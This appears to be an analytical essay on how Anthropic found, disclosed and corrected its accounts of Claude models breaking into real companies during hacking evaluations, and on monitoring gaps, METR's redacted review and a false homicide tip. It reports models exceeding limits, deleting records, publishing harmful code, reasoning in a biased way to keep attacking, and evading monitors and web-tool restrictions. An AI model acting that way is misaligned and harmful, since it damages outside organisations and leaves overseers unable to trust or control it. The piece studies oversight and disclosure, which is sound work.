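In these tests, the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems ran it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped after working out that the company was real.

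### Why the existing records had raised no alarm

Anthropic had kept the transcripts, but it mainly monitored other work, such as its internal coding agents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this monitoring missed evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. The company watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but otherwise it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

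Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. A random 10 percent sample would have had a 47 percent chance of including at least one of the six, and a 1 percent sample would have had a 6 percent chance. A reviewer would then have had to notice that the target was a real company, which was hard to spot because the test instructed the model to attack a company.

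Anthropic has since built software that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behavior in these incidents. That is encouraging, but it built them after learning what had happened, so new kinds of incident will be a harder test.

Anthropic found the January incident in August, more than six months later. If it had deleted its transcripts after six months, the minimum retention period in the EU's AI Act, its search would have missed the incident.

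### From 141,000 transcripts to 481 million

The July review covered cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought Claude might have had internet access. The AI agent that carried out the search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while assembling files for METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models. These transcripts recorded the January incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems. New York's police had similarly missed footage that their review board asked for.

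Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from its security researchers, many other kinds of evaluation, training runs and the logs of subagents, which are agents that carry out tasks for other agents. The company doesn't list customers' conversations among the sources, so the search provides little evidence about how Claude behaves in ordinary use.

Software first searched the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million, or about 2 percent. Claude then reviewed those. Anthropic reported that the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

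The 9.2 million transcripts were too many for people to search themselves. At one minute each, reading them would take about 153,000 hours, slightly longer than all the footage Washington's police cameras record in a year. Some would need far more than a minute, since each run in the four incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Finding the four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the search was thorough. A search that catches half of all such incidents would find all four about one time in sixteen. Anthropic also designed the search knowing what those four looked like. It reported only on cases at least as severe as the four, so readers couldn't tell how many less severe ones there were.

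### What Anthropic got wrong in July

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developers intend. Citing the reasoning Claude wrote during the runs, Anthropic said Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise.

Six weeks later, Anthropic wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action from the original run, one at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognized such evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions.

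The researchers also reran parts of the transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then mentioned this possibility more often but behaved much as before, and it abandoned its plan only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

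An agent's written reasoning, like an officer's commentary on a body camera recording, can reveal a motive, but it can also mislead reviewers. Anthropic tested this with a monitoring system that reads transcripts after the fact. The system flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when it couldn't. The reasoning did help the system catch an incident involving an internal research model, but only after the model had written about the harm it caused. Reviewers should therefore check an agent's actions both with and without its explanation.

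The September report also revised other parts of the July account. In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The September report added that the model had deleted records. Anthropic had also found the internal model's decision to stop somewhat reassuring in July. But when researchers reran that transcript from different points, the model usually continued the attack, so stopping may have been luck.

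Most of these corrections required the transcripts and access to the models, so outsiders couldn't have made them. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the corrections, but until it did, anyone who relied on the July report had too favorable a picture of what Claude had done.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

The break-ins happened in tests of hacking ability. A less dramatic case came from an exercise in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On July 18, one of the pages was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled out a form about one of the cases, writing "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

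CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that the police learned of the tip on October 7, when Anthropic notified them. They then found it in the website's records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators.

Anthropic's notice came 81 days after the tip. In response, the police demanded that technology companies take all appropriate steps to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers," they said in a statement quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

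Anthropic can notify people much faster than that. In July, it contacted the affected organizations three days after identifying the incidents. The police had their own record in this case, but it didn't help them because the tip looked ordinary and gave them no reason to suspect an AI company's test.

Two days after notifying the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes cases where Claude ran commands on a poorly secured server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins, with minimal real-world impact. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given. Anthropic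 has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

The report doesn't name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Both are good reasons, but journalists can't ask an unnamed organization whether the impact was minimal. They could ask the Philadelphia police because the police had spoken publicly, and the police took the incident more seriously than "minimal" suggests.

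### Who saw which records

The next table shows who could see evidence of these incidents.

| Party | What it could see |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every transcript it had kept, and the models themselves |
| Irregular | Records of the tests in its environments |
| Organizations whose systems Claude entered | Their own systems' records and what Anthropic told them |
| METR | Transcripts of the break-ins and others, plus interviews with staff |
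| US government | A White House briefing on the cases involving agencies, and a notice to each agency |
| The public | Anthropic's reports and one lightly redacted transcript |

METR has access to the break-in records under an agreement Anthropic announced in September. The investigation was to run for eight weeks at first, with extensions if both sides agreed. The agreement also covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with METR. This access is broader than that of New York's review board, whose investigators see only the footage that police staff select. However, METR's access depends on a contract that Anthropic could have chosen not to offer.

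Anthropic hasn't described any regulator having comparable access. Its July report mentions contacting Irregular, the three organizations and the software library, but it doesn't mention contacting a data protection authority, although Claude had reached a company's user data. The EU's logging duties wouldn't have given European regulators these transcripts either, since those duties don't cover an AI company's tests before a system goes on sale.

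Anthropic published only the transcript from the Mythos 5 incident, which worried the company most. Anthropic said it couldn't release the other transcripts yet without exposing the affected organizations. New York's police also chose what to publish after Miguel Richards's death, but their video left out the minutes that made the officers look worst. Anthropic's choice is more reassuring, and readers can check its account of the Mythos 5 incident against nearly the whole record, but they have only its summaries of the other three.

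### When METR could read the evidence but not publish it

METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff worked at the company without payment from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

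Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. It redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and state whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Unlike viewers of the edited Richards video, readers therefore know roughly what was left out.

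The redactions still matter a lot because the public evidence is compatible with either a slight speed-up or a very large one. METR's main public measurement, based on benchmark scores, shows progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4. Readers have to trust METR that the redacted evidence supports a figure of about two.

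Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Details of what makes AI research faster are valuable to competitors, and the company argues that the whole field should be able to slow down. But the same reason could justify hiding almost anything informative about its research, and only Anthropic and METR can judge whether each redaction was necessary. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the report. He also supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the evidence.

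METR's access was useful despite the redactions. In a risk report published in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research a lot, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

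The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI that accelerates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Without METR, the public would have had only the more confident version of the August report.

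### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI disclosed its own break-in before Anthropic started looking for one. OpenAI called the break-in a "significant security incident", according to Fortune (2026). In September, it also released six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behavior by its models. METR has published a brief independent investigation of how the agents reasoned and worked together in the Hugging Face case, so OpenAI is no longer the only source for that account.

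In its July report, Anthropic compared its incidents with OpenAI's, mostly to its own advantage. It correctly noted that OpenAI's models had escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, while Claude had used a connection that someone left open by mistake. It also argued that Claude had reasonably mistaken the real systems for simulations. The Decoder repeated this argument in its coverage, but Anthropic's later research undermined it.

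A company that searches more transcripts will find more incidents, so the number each company has disclosed doesn't show whose models behave better. A fair comparison would require searching similar records in the same way at both companies.

OpenAI's disclosure also gave Anthropic enough detail to build a simplified simulation of the attack. None of Anthropic's released Claude models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks attacked it in 38 percent of runs. Outsiders could run similar tests on other companies' models if more companies published such details.

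### How far to trust voluntary disclosure

There is good reason to believe what Anthropic reported, because the company volunteered information that made it look bad. The organizations it reached had noticed nothing, so it could probably have kept quiet about at least some of the break-ins. Its later reports made its models look worse. It also disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises in respecting boundaries, partly because employees found that version more usable. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

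It is harder to assess what Anthropic left out, because the company chose which transcripts to search, built the search software, decided which cases were severe, and chose the transcript it published. The July search missed an incident even though Anthropic seems to have been trying to find them all, so a less careful company could miss many more without lying.

Others could also have reported some incidents like these. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in one of the institute's tests. The institute could report this because it had run the test. Irregular might also have found the break-ins in its records. But only Anthropic could search all 481 million transcripts, and outsiders would have struggled to connect the Philadelphia tip to Claude.

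METR or another independent evaluator could check how complete such a search is without reading millions of transcripts. It could hide 60 realistic fake incidents in the archive, without telling the company's search team which incidents were fake, and count how many the search finds. If the search found all 60, we could be fairly confident that it catches at least 95 percent of incidents like the planted ones. The test wouldn't cover kinds of misbehavior that nobody had thought to plant, or transcripts that the company had left out of the archive. To detect missing transcripts, the evaluator would need an independent list of every run, with digital fingerprints of the transcripts stored outside the company to show that nobody had removed or changed any.
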